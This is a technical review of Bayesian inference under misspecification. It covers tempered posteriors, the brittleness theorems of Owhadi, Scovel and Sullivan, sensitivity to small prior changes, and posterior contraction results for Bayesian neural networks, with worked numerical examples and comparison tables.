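Like other forms of tempering, SafeBayes cannot repair a prior that has too little mass near the closest distribution. It also cannot make that distribution suitable for every purpose. For example, someone who wants the smallest absolute error may need different coefficients from those that minimise squared error. Replacing the likelihood with a function of the absolute error solves this for one purpose, but the supplement lists conflicts between several purposes as an open problem. It is also unclear whether credible sets around the closest parameter can have a valid meaning in general. The chosen learning rate also depends on the order of the observations, even when that order is arbitrary.

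### Would a better noise model solve the problem?

In this regression, the simple model wins if we allow one noise variance at the point where all the covariates are zero and another everywhere else. The exact points then affect only their own variance. In the comparison with 60 observations, the exponent of the bracket falls from 31 to 16 because only the 30 noisy points count. The fit still improves by a factor of 13, but this now raises the evidence by a factor of about 10^18 instead of 10^35. That is less than the penalty of 10^23, so the simple model is favored by about 10^5 to 1.

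Grünwald and van Ommen agree that anyone who wants to understand the data should improve the model. They treat a learning rate far below one as a sign that the model needs revision. In their experiment, a plot of the predicted variance against the covariate would show the problem, because the variance is much smaller near zero than elsewhere, which contradicts the assumption of constant noise.

Knowing which assumption to relax is difficult. Grünwald and Langford argue that a modeller often has no idea how the noise arises and cannot include every way it might depend on the features. Decision trees offer a partial solution in classification. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and the usual Bayesian version gives each leaf its own error rate. The set of all such trees can represent any relation between features and labels, which avoids misspecification but makes the model much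 larger. The prior must then meet the conditions for consistency in infinite-dimensional models.

Another idea is to add all the mixtures to the model, which makes it convex and rules out hypercompression. Grünwald and Langford warn that the posterior may then converge to the mixture closest in KL divergence, which can classify worse than the best single classifier. Similarly, in the example with two slopes, a mixture with the wrong weights has a better log-loss than the best member but a worse squared error. Equal weights remove the conflict in that example, but this is not guaranteed in general.

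### Other ways to choose the learning rate

Most later methods set the learning rate to make credible sets more accurate, and Jewson describes several of them. Holmes and Walker set the rate so that the tempered posterior gains as much information from an experiment as expected under a correct model. Lyddon and colleagues calibrate the posterior against a Bayesian form of resampling, and Syring and Martin adjust the rate until credible sets have the desired coverage. Miller and Dunson instead derive a tempered posterior by conditioning on the data being close to the observed values rather than exactly equal to them.

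In the regression with exact points, matching the variance would be enough. At the closest distribution, the slope of the log-likelihood for each coefficient has a variance of 40, while the curvature is 20. A learning rate of 20/40, or one half, therefore gives the coefficients the correct spread in large samples and reverses the odds, which had favoured the model with 50 covariates. But this calculation uses the true distribution, which the statistician doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen also point out that Syring and Martin assume the posterior is consistent at every fixed learning rate. Hypercompression can violate that assumption, and the correct spread is of little use if the posterior is centred on the wrong coefficients.

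Agnoletto and colleagues (2025) give the learning rate a more direct interpretation. As Jewson reports, they show that a tempered posterior in linear regression follows from specifying only the mean and variance of the responses, without a full noise distribution. The noise need not be normal, but the user still has to describe how the variance behaves, and the assumption that fails in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment is constant variance.

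## How small changes to the model can reverse the posterior

A better noise model or a smaller learning rate can correct a known defect, but the corrected model is still an approximation, and a slightly different one would often have been equally reasonable. In simple problems, the choice between them hardly matters. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) describes a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is 0.91. If the ordinary coins actually land heads 49% of the time, the correct answer is 0.925, and someone who assumes they are fair and also miscounts the coins as 100 gets 0.912.

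Owhadi and colleagues prove that this stability can disappear when the observations are continuous measurements. Two people with the same data and almost the same model may then reach opposite conclusions. Owhadi and colleagues call this extreme sensitivity brittleness.

### What counts as a small change

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is 0.001, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most 0.001.

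The Prokhorov distance also stays small when values shift slightly. It is the smallest ε for which one distribution gives every set at most ε more probability than the other gives to all points within ε of that set. A distribution that always produces 0.5 and one that always produces 0.501 have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, but a Prokhorov distance of 0.001. On the usual spaces, convergence in this distance is the same as weak convergence.

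Two distributions can also be close in the sense that they share their first few moments, which are the averages of X, X², X³ and so on. They can still give very different probabilities to extreme values. Owhadi and colleagues point out that a distribution with the same mean and variance as a normal one can give a probability of 1/36 to values six or more standard deviations from the mean, about 14 million times the normal probability.

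### The brittleness theorems

The theorems concern data recorded to a finite precision δ, so we know only that each value lies within δ of the recorded number. The first theorem's main assumption is that the largest probability any hypothesis gives to any such interval tends to zero as δ shrinks. Most models for continuous data satisfy this assumption.

Suppose we can alter every hypothesis in the model by a total variation or Prokhorov distance of up to α, while keeping the prior weights the same. However small α is, if the observations are precise enough, these alterations can give a chosen quantity almost any posterior expected value between its lowest and highest values in the original model. This range leaves out values that occur only in a set of hypotheses with a combined prior probability of zero. The required precision depends on α, but not on the number of observations or their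 values.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) illustrates the second theorem with the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. A statistician specifies the joint prior distribution of the first k moments, and therefore the prior distribution of the mean, but leaves the rest of the prior open. However large k is, the possible posterior values of the mean extend from 0 to 1 in the limit of perfectly precise data.

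Owhadi and Scovel calculated how precise the data must be in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013). With one observation and a uniform prior on the possible moments, the highest posterior value of the mean is at least

1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1))

The prior value is 0.5. For the bound to guarantee a posterior value of 0.9, δ must be about 10^−6 when k = 1, 4 × 10^−11 when k = 2, and 2 × 10^−44 when k = 10. Many instruments can measure to one part in a million, but none to one part in 10^44. The bound does not rule out brittleness at coarser precision, but Owhadi and colleagues agree that, at a given precision, fixing enough moments seems to remove it.

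### A notch around the observation

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the first theorem with a single observation of 0.5 from an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The goal is to estimate the mean of that distribution. Model A has one parameter θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each of its densities is a mixture of two parts:

weight 1 − θ on a density proportional to (1 − x)^(1/θ), and weight θ on a density proportional to x^(1/(1 − θ))

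Most of the probability is near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. By symmetry, the expected mean is 0.5 both before and after the observation.

Model B is the same except for a narrow notch around 0.5. Inside the notch, the density of every hypothesis with θ below 0.999 is a billion times lower. If the notch is one millionth wide, the total variation distance between the two versions of any hypothesis is less than one millionth. It would usually take more than a million observations for one to land in the notch.

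Under model A, an observation of 0.5 is strong evidence against values of θ above 0.999, and their posterior probability is about one in 840,000. Under model B, only the hypotheses with these values have no notch, so the same observation favours them by about 1,200 to 1. The posterior expected mean rises from 0.5 to 0.998. If the notch were instead in the hypotheses with θ above 0.001, the posterior expected mean would be close to zero.

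Even with a thousand observations, changing the probability a hypothesis gives to one recorded value can be enough to reverse the posterior. The likelihood is a product, so a hypothesis that gives one recorded value practically no probability ends up with less posterior probability than the others, however well it predicted the remaining 999. Collecting more data therefore does not prevent the reversal.

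The notch would have little effect if the record were less precise. Suppose the observer learns only that the value lies between 0.49 and 0.51, an event with an average probability of 0.0084 under model A. If no hypothesis moves by more than 0.0001 in total variation, the expected mean changes by at most about 0.013. The change is no longer limited in this way when the record is so precise that its probability is smaller than the permitted change. Rounding each observation also stops helping as the series grows, because small changes to the probabilities of individual observations multiply. Owhadi and colleagues also conclude that a fixed precision does not prevent brittleness as the data accumulate.

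### The derivative of the posterior

A small change to the prior can have the same effect. Suppose a base model gives each of ten independent observations a probability of 0.01, so their joint probability is 10^−20. Moving one millionth of the prior weight to a new hypothesis that predicts exactly these ten values changes no probability by more than one in a million before the data are seen. Once they are seen, the odds in favour of the new hypothesis are 10^−6/10^−20, or about 10^14 to 1.

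If the new hypothesis were limited to independent draws from one distribution, it would fit ten different observed values best by giving each a probability of 0.1. The odds in its favour would then be about 10,000 to 1.

Diaconis and Freedman had derived a general formula for this effect in their 1986 paper. If we move a small weight ε to one hypothesis, its posterior probability rises by about

ε × (likelihood of that hypothesis) ÷ (average likelihood under the prior)

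The size of the derivative of the posterior with respect to the prior is the largest value of this ratio, which is the maximum likelihood divided by the average likelihood. In the example with ten observations, the ratio is 10^20 if we count the new hypothesis among the candidates. The linear formula therefore applies only when the new hypothesis has a prior weight far below 10^−20. With a prior weight of one millionth, it receives almost all of the posterior probability.

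For a coin with a uniform prior, the ratio is 2.9 after seven heads in ten tosses and 27.5 after 700 heads in 1,000. *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference* (Gustafson and Wasserman, 1995) shows that the ratio grows like n^(k/2) for a regular model with k parameters. A hundred times as much data multiplies it by 10 with one parameter and by 10^10 with ten. So the posterior seems to become more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate, even though the prior eventually stops mattering by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

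For the coin, the two results are compatible because the worst change moves weight to the observed proportion of heads, where the posterior is already concentrated. If the prior put a lump of weight of one millionth at 0.7, the lump would need more than a trillion tosses to gain half the posterior weight, even if exactly 70% of them were heads. By then it would hardly change anyone's opinion about the coin. The large ratio is harmful only if the hypothesis that gains weight implies a different value for the quantity of interest than the rest of the posterior does.

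Gustafson and Wasserman consider the size of the derivative an unsuitable measure of sensitivity, though they note that Diaconis and Freedman introduced it for another purpose. Excluding lumps of probability does not stop the derivative from growing, because changes with bounded densities can have the same effect. Measuring the changes by KL divergence or Hellinger distance does not stop it either, but restricting the allowed changes can. For a normal mean with a normal prior, the sensitivity falls like 1/√n if the alternatives are normal priors with the same variance. In *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, Gustafson finds that the set of allowed changes has to become less rich as the number of parameters grows.

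### Is it fair to choose the model after seeing the data?

The most common objection is that nobody would use model B. Its notch is exactly where the observation fell, so its designer must have known the observation beforehand. Owhadi and colleagues reply that Bayesian sensitivity analysis, an established way to check conclusions, always looks for the worst prior given the data, so dismissing their result for this reason would mean dismissing the whole method. They also doubt that anyone can define "too much" dependence on the data without circular reasoning.

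The objection still matters to anyone who must choose a model in advance. Suppose the data come from the base model, with the true hypothesis drawn from its prior, and every hypothesis in the alternative model is within α of its counterpart in total variation. For n observations, the average total variation distance between the two posteriors is then at most 2nα. With 100 observations and α equal to one millionth, this bound is 0.0002, and a notch fixed in advance will almost certainly miss the data.

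This guarantee fails if the base model is wrong, and an ordinary alternative model can then reverse the posterior. For example, suppose the faulty instrument described earlier gives 1,000 readings, of which ten are exactly 100 and the rest are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Under a model of normal readings with variance 1, the data favour a mean of 1 over a mean of 0 by about 10^217 to 1. Now suppose every hypothesis also allows each reading a probability of 0.001 of being drawn uniformly from between −1,000 and 1,000. This changes no hypothesis by more than 0.001 in total variation, but the data now favour a mean of 0 by about 10^215 to 1. A modeller could make this change before seeing the data, and most statisticians would call it an improvement. It reverses the result because the original model gave readings near 100 almost no probability, so a tiny absolute change multiplied their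 probability enormously.

Owhadi and Scovel later studied sensitivity without fixing the observed data. They asked how much a slight change in the prior changes the distribution of posteriors across all the data sets that the true distribution could produce. Small changes can still have large effects, because the posterior's consistency can depend on whether the prior puts a tiny amount of probability near the truth.

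In the coin example, suppose the person who spread the prior evenly between 0 and 0.5 moves one millionth of the weight to a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 8 × 10^30 to 1 in favour of the new component, and the posterior concentrates around 0.7 instead of 0.5. This sensitivity to a small change in the prior lets the person learn the coin's true bias.

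The statistician Christian Hennig found such examples unremarkable when he commented on *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel's online update on their work. He asked why anyone would want a prior that gives zero probability to a neighbourhood of a serious candidate, and suggested that Bayesians can avoid priors that "look silly". Owhadi and Scovel agreed in part. If the parameters form a bounded (more exactly, compact) set and the model contains the truth, a prior that puts weight near every parameter is robust in this sense. If the parameter set is unbounded, some neighbourhoods always have less prior weight than the permitted change. If the model is wrong, they argue, even a smooth, sensible prior is not robust, and how far it falls short depends on how wrong the model is.

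The practical concern is repeated updating, as in a climate model that uses each posterior as the next prior. Computers usually only approximate these posteriors. Deleting a hypothesis with probability one in a billion hardly changes the posterior in total variation, but the next batch of data might have favoured that hypothesis by 10^14 to 1. An algorithm that converges in total variation may therefore not be good enough for repeated updating.

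These arguments do not show how often brittleness causes serious errors in practice. In the comments on *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, Owhadi mentions hearing that five or six analyses of the total oil leaked from the Deepwater Horizon well gave intervals with no value in common. He calls this evidence anecdotal and has no reference for it.

### Closeness in likelihood

Another objection is that total variation is the wrong measure of a change to the model, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and so depends on their ratios. Lowering a probability from 10^−6 to 10^−15 is negligible in total variation but divides the likelihood by a billion. Measuring changes by ratios, as KL divergence does, might therefore restore stability.

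Requiring a small KL divergence rules out only some notches. It excludes any notch that removes all the probability, because the divergence is then infinite. But it allows model B, whose KL divergence from model A is at most 0.000016 for any θ because an observation so rarely falls in the notch. A small KL divergence limits the average change in the log-likelihood, whereas the brittleness theorems concern the worst case. The limit on the average is reassuring for data drawn from the model, and Owhadi and colleagues accept that measuring changes to the model by KL divergence gives robustness for the distribution of posteriors.

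Owhadi and Scovel give other reasons for not relying on closeness in KL divergence. They argue that no one can check it with discrete data. It also requires the model to give positive probability to everything that can happen, which may be too much to assume when certifying a safety-critical system. In function spaces, most pairs of distributions concentrate on sets that do not overlap, so their KL divergence is infinite.

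A stricter requirement does give stability for any particular data set. Suppose the alternative model assigns every possible observation, under every hypothesis, a probability within a factor of 1.001 of the original. After n observations, the posterior odds between any two hypotheses then differ by a factor of at most 1.001^(2n). This bound is 1.22 for 100 observations but about 5 × 10^8 for 10,000, so the guarantee weakens as the data accumulate unless the models also become closer.

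### Learning and robustness

A third objection is that the theorems describe the worst case over an enormous class of models. Fixing even a thousand moments still leaves infinitely many features free. Owhadi and colleagues answer that no one can specify infinitely many features of a prior in finite time, so a person's stated beliefs are always consistent with such a class. They concede that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

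They also tried to shrink the class by excluding hypotheses that make the data very improbable. In their example, the goal is to estimate the probability that an observation is at least 3/4, given only that the mean is expected to be 3/8. The highest possible prior value is 1/2, which a prior reaches by giving equal weight to a distribution entirely at 3/4 and one entirely at 0. Without further restrictions, sufficiently precise data can raise the highest posterior value to 1.

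Now suppose every hypothesis must give the observed data a probability within a factor of 2 of some reference value. The likelihoods of two hypotheses can then differ by at most a factor of 4, so even prior odds become at most 4 to 1. The highest posterior value is 0.8, in the limit of perfect precision. With a factor of 10, the odds can reach 100 to 1 and the highest value is about 0.99. With a factor of 1, the posterior stays at 1/2, but then the data have the same probability under every hypothesis and no one can learn from them.

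Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. This is true when the prior information does not determine which hypotheses predict the data well. If a scientific theory does determine this, everyone updates by the same likelihood ratio of 4. The bag of coins is stable because everyone agrees on how a fair coin and a trick coin behave.

Owhadi and colleagues compare the situation to solving differential equations numerically, where a scheme can become unstable if its time step is too large for its grid. A known condition prevents this instability, and they ask whether Bayesian inference needs a similar one. They suggest it would depend on how well we know the probability of the data and how precisely we record the data. Meanwhile, they recommend using coarser models when information is limited and checking the model's predictions against the data.

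### Stability theorems for inverse problems

Stability theorems do exist for Bayesian inverse problems, an important class of infinite-dimensional problems. The unknown is usually a function, and the data are noisy measurements of its effects. *Brittleness and Robustness of Bayesian Inference* (Sullivan, Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) gives the example of inferring how permeable the ground is at every point from water pressure at a few locations. A computer simulation predicts the pressures for any proposed permeability.

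Andrew Stuart and others have proved positive results for problems in which an unknown function is inferred from measurements using a simulation. Under suitable conditions on the prior and the simulation, a small change in the measurements changes the posterior, in Hellinger distance, by at most a constant times the size of the change. A similar bound holds for small errors in the simulation. Refining the grid for the unknown function therefore does not by itself make the posterior unstable.

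If the log-likelihood of every hypothesis changes by at most η, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule each change by a factor of at most e^η, so the posterior probability of any set changes by a factor of at most e^(2η), in any number of dimensions. Suppose there are ten pressure readings, and the simulation error on each is at most 1% of the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Then the log-likelihood changes by at most about 0.3 for every permeability that fits each reading to within three standard deviations. It can change by more for hypotheses that fit worse, so the theorems need conditions on the prior and the likelihood to limit the contribution of those hypotheses.

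These theorems are compatible with the brittleness results because they allow different changes. They fix the prior, the number of measurements and the noise level, and consider only changes that are small on the log-likelihood scale, which excludes notches. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) describes stability under changes to the prior as a subtle topic, especially when the model is misspecified, and notes that brittleness also occurs when closeness is measured by Hellinger distance.

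### Conditioning on approximate data

An ordinary posterior conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior conditions only on the model having produced data whose distribution is close to that of the observed data. This is reasonable if the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of what the model describes.

Conditioning on a range of outcomes instead of the exact data can protect against a hypothesis tailored to the data. Suppose we give a weight of one millionth to a hypothesis that predicts the exact sequence of 1,000 coin tosses, 700 of them heads, and the remaining weight to a uniform prior on the chance of heads. If we condition on the exact sequence, the odds are more than 10^260 to 1 in favour of the tailored hypothesis. If we condition only on the number of heads being between 690 and 710, the uniform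 prior gives this event a probability of 21/1,001, or about 0.021, and the tailored hypothesis gives it 1. The odds are then about 21,000 to 1 against the tailored hypothesis. The event still carries most of the information about the coin, since it rules out chances of heads far from 0.7.

Miller and Dunson measure closeness by KL divergence and give the allowed divergence an exponential prior with mean 1/c. For models of independent observations, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with a learning rate of c/(c + n), where n is the number of observations. With c = 100, the 1,000 tosses count as about 91, and the 95% credible interval for the chance of heads runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.78. Even with unlimited data, the posterior is never more concentrated than one from 100 tosses. The method is less sensitive to small errors in the model, but its posterior doesn't converge to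 a single value.

The statistician has to choose c, which amounts to stating how wrong the model may be. The tempered approximation also cannot repair a notch that gives an observation zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A measure of closeness that allows small shifts in the values would handle a narrow notch better, because data just beside the notch would also count as a match. In 2017, *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* still listed the question of whether coarsening gives robust inferences in general as a topic of current research.

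## Bayesian neural networks: theorems and computed posteriors

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind, which has one hidden layer, the output for an input x is

f(x) = a₁ρ(u₁·x + b₁) + … + a_kρ(u_k·x + b_k)

where the a's, u's and b's are the weights and ρ(t), the ReLU function, is the larger of t and zero. Each of the k terms is a hidden unit, and k is the width. With one input, each unit contributes a straight line with one kink, so two units are enough to produce |x − 0.5| = ρ(x − 0.5) + ρ(0.5 − x). Deep networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next, and the number of layers is the depth.

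A Bayesian neural network has a prior on its weights, which the data update to a posterior, whereas ordinary training looks for one good set of weights. Each set of weights gives a function, so the prior on weights also defines a prior on functions. The prior probability of a set of functions is the probability of drawing weights that produce one of them.

Many different settings of the weights give the same function. Doubling u₁ and b₁ while halving a₁ leaves the function unchanged, as does renumbering the units, which can be done in 3.6 million ways for ten units. The posterior on the weights therefore can't concentrate at a single point. The theorems are about the posterior on functions, which can.

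Most of the theorems assume that each response equals f₀(x), the true function at the input, plus independent normal noise. If the noise variance is 1, the KL divergence of another function f from the truth is half the mean squared difference between f and f₀. KL support then only requires the prior to give positive probability to networks whose mean squared difference from f₀ is arbitrarily small. This is easy to arrange because large enough networks can approximate any continuous function. Establishing how fast the posterior contracts is harder.

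### How a contraction proof works

The first step is to approximate the target by a network. Suppose f₀ has one input between 0 and 1, takes values between −1 and 1, and never has a slope steeper than 1. Joining its values at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 with straight lines gives a function that is always within 0.05 of f₀. A network with a constant term and ten hidden units, whose kinks are fixed at 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, can produce this function. Only the starting value and the ten changes of slope, eleven numbers in all, have to be right.

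The second step is to bound the prior probability near this network. Suppose the prior draws each of the eleven numbers uniformly between −3 and 3. If each is within 0.0077 of its target, the function moves by at most another 0.05, so it stays within 0.1 of f₀. The prior probability that all eleven are this close is about 3 × 10^−29, or e^−66. The general contraction theorem requires a prior probability of at least e^(−Cnε²) for a radius ε. With ε = 0.1 and C = 1, this holds from about 6,600 observations. For ε = 0.05, the network needs 21 numbers and greater precision, and the requirement rises to about 61,000 observations.

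Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, give the general calculation for networks with one hidden layer. If the target has d inputs and smoothness s, an accuracy of ε requires about ε^(−d/s) units. Smoothness s, which is at most 1 here, means that the function changes by at most a constant times h^s when the input moves by h. Minus the log of the prior probability is roughly the number of units times log(1/ε). Setting this equal to nε² gives a contraction rate of n^(−s/(2s + d)), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, s and d are both 1, so halving the radius should require 8 times as much data, or about 9 times with the logarithmic factor.

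The third step is to show that the model does not contain so many wrong networks that one of them fits by chance. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, do this by limiting the number of nonzero weights and requiring the prior to give exponentially little probability to networks above the limit. Many later papers use a tempered posterior because it doesn't need this step.

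The constants in such proofs can be large. With a learning rate of one half, the bound that Nguyen and colleagues use puts nearly all of the tempered posterior within a root-mean-square distance of about 0.4 from f₀ after the 6,600 observations. If the inputs are spread evenly, some constant function is always within 0.29 of f₀. The theorem therefore gives a correct rate but no useful guarantee at this sample size, although the posterior may be much closer to f₀ than the bound implies.

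### From sparse priors to a single fixed prior

A network with a fixed width can approximate most functions only to a limited accuracy, so the prior has to allow larger networks as the data accumulate. The right size depends on the smoothness of f₀, which is usually unknown. A prior is called adaptive if it doesn't depend on this smoothness but its posterior still contracts at nearly the best possible rate.

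Polson and Ročková use a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either exactly zero or drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. All patterns with the same number of nonzero weights are equally likely. The ideal number of nonzero weights grows like n^(d/(2s + d)), which depends on the smoothness s, so they also put a prior on the size of the network. The depth still has to grow like log n, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020), which restates their result.

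Sampling from such a posterior is difficult because there are so many possible patterns of zero weights. There are about 10^2,430 ways to choose 1,000 nonzero weights out of 100,000. Insung Kong and Yongdai Kim later proved similar rates for fully connected networks, in which no weight has to be zero and the weights can have normal priors. The network's width is random under their prior, and its dimensions again depend on n.

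Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, fix the size of the network instead of learning it. For n observations, they set the width to √n and the depth to slightly more than log n, which gives at least 90,000 weights when n = 10,000. Every weight has a heavy-tailed prior, such as a Cauchy distribution, with a tiny scale. At the same n, the scale is below 10^−36, so almost all the weights are practically zero under the prior. But a weight with a Cauchy prior of scale 10^−36 still exceeds 1 in absolute value with probability 6 × 10^−37. Under a normal prior with that scale, the probability would be around e^(−5 × 10^71). The heavy tail therefore allows a few weights to be large where the data support it, without too large a penalty from the prior, much as a spike-and-slab prior does.

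Their main results concern tempered posteriors. They also prove a result for the ordinary posterior, but it needs an unusual prior on the noise variance, a gamma distribution with shape (1 − b)n/2 + 1 and rate b, where b lies between 0 and 1. With b = 1/2 and 10,000 observations, this prior has a mean of about 5,000, even if the true variance is 1. The result holds because multiplying the prior by the normal likelihood gives a tempered likelihood with learning rate b, in which the variance parameter is the noise variance divided by b. The ordinary posterior under this prior is therefore a tempered posterior, and with b = 1/2 it overestimates the noise variance by a factor of about two.

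In *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) return to sparse networks and prove their results for the ordinary posterior without this device. Besov spaces include functions with jumps and functions that are much smoother in some directions than in others. The width and the number of nonzero weights have priors, but the depth is set to a multiple of log n, and how large that multiple must be depends on the unknown smoothness. The results also cover continuous priors that shrink most weights towards zero. These priors must put nearly all their probability extremely close to zero, which excludes the horseshoe, a popular shrinkage prior.

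In *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026) mainly study the tails of the prior. Their prior densities are proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p), which are normal for p = 2 and have heavier tails for smaller p. They first put these priors on the coefficients of a series, where the size of the k-th coefficient falls like k^(−1/2 − α). If the true smoothness s is less than α, the posterior contracts at the rate n^(−s/(2s + 1 + p(α − s))). With α = 2 and s = 1, the exponent is 0.20 for p = 2, 0.25 for p = 1 and 0.31 for p = 1/4, while the optimal exponent is 0.33. For p up to 1, they prove that the ordinary posterior can't contract faster than this for every such function.

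For networks with one hidden layer, Agapiou and colleagues reach nearly the optimal rate by letting p shrink like 2/log n. The width then grows like n, and the scale of the weights shrinks faster than n^(−2.5). They relate this to deep networks with normal weights, whose outputs have tails like those of a density with p equal to 2 divided by the depth. A depth of log n would therefore produce similar tails without heavy-tailed weights, although this comparison is informal.

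All these priors change with n. A person with such a prior would hold different beliefs about the same function depending on how many observations were planned, which is hard to defend if the prior is meant to describe beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues show that one fixed prior can do nearly as well for networks with one hidden layer, using a tempered posterior, for smoothness up to 1. The prior draws a random width k and then the weights. Large widths must not be too improbable. A probability of 2^(−k) is acceptable, but one proportional to e^(−k²) is not, because at k = 100 the log probability is about −10,000 instead of −69. The weights can have a fixed Cauchy distribution, or they can be uniform or normal if the allowed size of the output weights grows with k.

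Physics-informed networks approximate the solution of a differential equation, such as the steady temperature inside a solid, given the heat sources and the surface temperature. Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Posterior Concentration of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elliptic PDEs*, assume noisy measurements of the sources at n random interior points and of the solution at n points on the boundary. Their sparse prior has a fixed depth, set from a known upper bound on the smoothness, and none of its settings depends on n.

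The rate is n^(−(s − 2)/(d + 2(s − 2))), with s − 2 in place of the usual smoothness s because the equation involves second derivatives. In three dimensions with s = 4, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. The error combines the mismatch in the equation and at the boundary. Zhao and Lu note that a small error doesn't guarantee accurate gradients of the solution.

| Work | Posterior | Set from the sample size | Needed about the truth |
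|---|---|---|---|
| Polson and Ročková | Ordinary | Depth | A bound on the function |
| Castillo and Egels | Mostly tempered | Depth, width and scale of the weights | A bound on the function, for squared error |
| Lee and colleagues | Ordinary | Depth | A depth multiple large enough for the smoothness; bounds on the function and the noise |
| Agapiou and colleagues | Tempered | Width, scale and tails of the weights | Smoothness of at most 2; a bound on the function, for squared error |
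| Nguyen and colleagues | Tempered | Nothing | Smoothness of at most 1 |
| Zhao and Lu | Ordinary | Nothing | Upper bounds on the smoothness and size of the solution |

### The effect of dimension

At the rate n^(−s/(2s + d)), halving the error takes 2^(2 + d/s) times as much data. For a function with smoothness 2 and 100 inputs, this factor is 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15. If only four inputs matter, it is 2^4, or 16. No prior or training method can improve on the first factor for all functions with 100 inputs and smoothness 2, because no estimator can achieve a faster rate over that class.

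The theorems that guarantee faster learning therefore assume that the function or the data are simpler than the number of inputs suggests. Some assume that f₀ is a composition of functions with few inputs each. Suppose f₀ combines 100 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, using two-input functions of smoothness 2. The dimension in the rate is then 2, and halving the error takes 8 times as much data. Castillo and Egels show that their posterior attains this rate, up to logarithmic factors, even though the prior doesn't specify which inputs are combined.

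The function may also be rough in a few directions and very smooth in the others. If the smoothness in direction j is s_j, the exponent d/s becomes the sum of 1/s_j over all directions. With smoothness 2 in four directions and smoothness 96 in the other 96, the sum is 3, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data. Lee and colleagues prove near-optimal rates of this kind, including for compositions. But 96 derivatives in most directions is a strong assumption, and the true function must satisfy it whatever the prior.

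The inputs may also lie on a surface of low dimension, as photographs might among all possible arrays of pixels. Castillo and Egels prove that the dimension of the surface then replaces the number of inputs, for networks of width n instead of √n. Their theorem covers only the error on new inputs drawn from the same distribution, which all lie on the surface, so it gives no guarantee for inputs even slightly off the surface.

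### What the theorems assume

The regression theorems above assume normal noise with the same variance at every input. The data in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment violated the constant-variance assumption, and the posterior overfitted. Castillo and Egels allow an unknown variance, and Lee and colleagues extend their results to yes-or-no responses, but none of these results cover a model with the wrong kind of noise.

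The observations must also be independent. Successive words in a text depend on each other, as do the observations of a system whose actions affect what it observes next. Lee and colleagues also list convolutional networks and transformers, the standard designs for images and text, as future work.

Most of the theorems describe the exact posterior, but training by gradient descent produces a single set of weights. Castillo and Egels partly address this mismatch with a theorem on variational approximations, which replace the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. In the family they use, all weights are independent and each has its own location and scale. The best such approximation contracts at the same rate as the tempered posterior. The theorem assumes that the computer finds this best approximation, but an optimisation over 180,000 numbers is not guaranteed to find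 it.

Contraction also does not guarantee that credible sets have the right coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* uses contraction as the first step towards a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for sparse networks, which would address coverage. Nguyen and colleagues say that their tempered intervals have no coverage guarantee. In their plotted examples, the true function has a sharp low point in the middle of the range, where none of the 95% intervals contains the true value, even with 4,096 observations.

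### Posteriors computed on small problems

Agapiou and colleagues compared priors on a function with one input and smoothness 1, averaging over 100 simulated data sets. The table gives the typical error of the posterior mean for networks with one hidden layer. The first four rows use a scale that does not depend on the true smoothness. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.37.

| Prior on the weights | 400 observations | 4,000 observations |
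|---|---|---|
| Normal (p = 2) | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| p = 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| p = 1/4 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| p shrinking with n, width n | 0.068 | 0.027 |

Under the normal prior, ten times as much data did not help, because the scale of the weights is only about 0.0006 for 4,000 observations. For a unit to change the slope of the function by one half, its weight must be almost 900 times this scale. A weight that large lowers the log of the normal density by about 390,000 compared with a weight of zero, while a perfect fit to all 4,000 observations would improve the log-likelihood by only about 60,000 over predicting zero. With p = 1/4, the same weight lowers the log prior density by 22.

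The normal prior has a smaller error with a larger scale. When Agapiou and colleagues set the scale from the true smoothness, the normal prior's error fell to 0.211 for 4,000 observations, but the error of the prior with p = 1/4 was still much smaller, at 0.041. For series priors with α = 2, the normal prior's error fell from 0.119 to 0.074, a factor of 1.61, compared with the factor of 1.58 that the theoretical rate implies.

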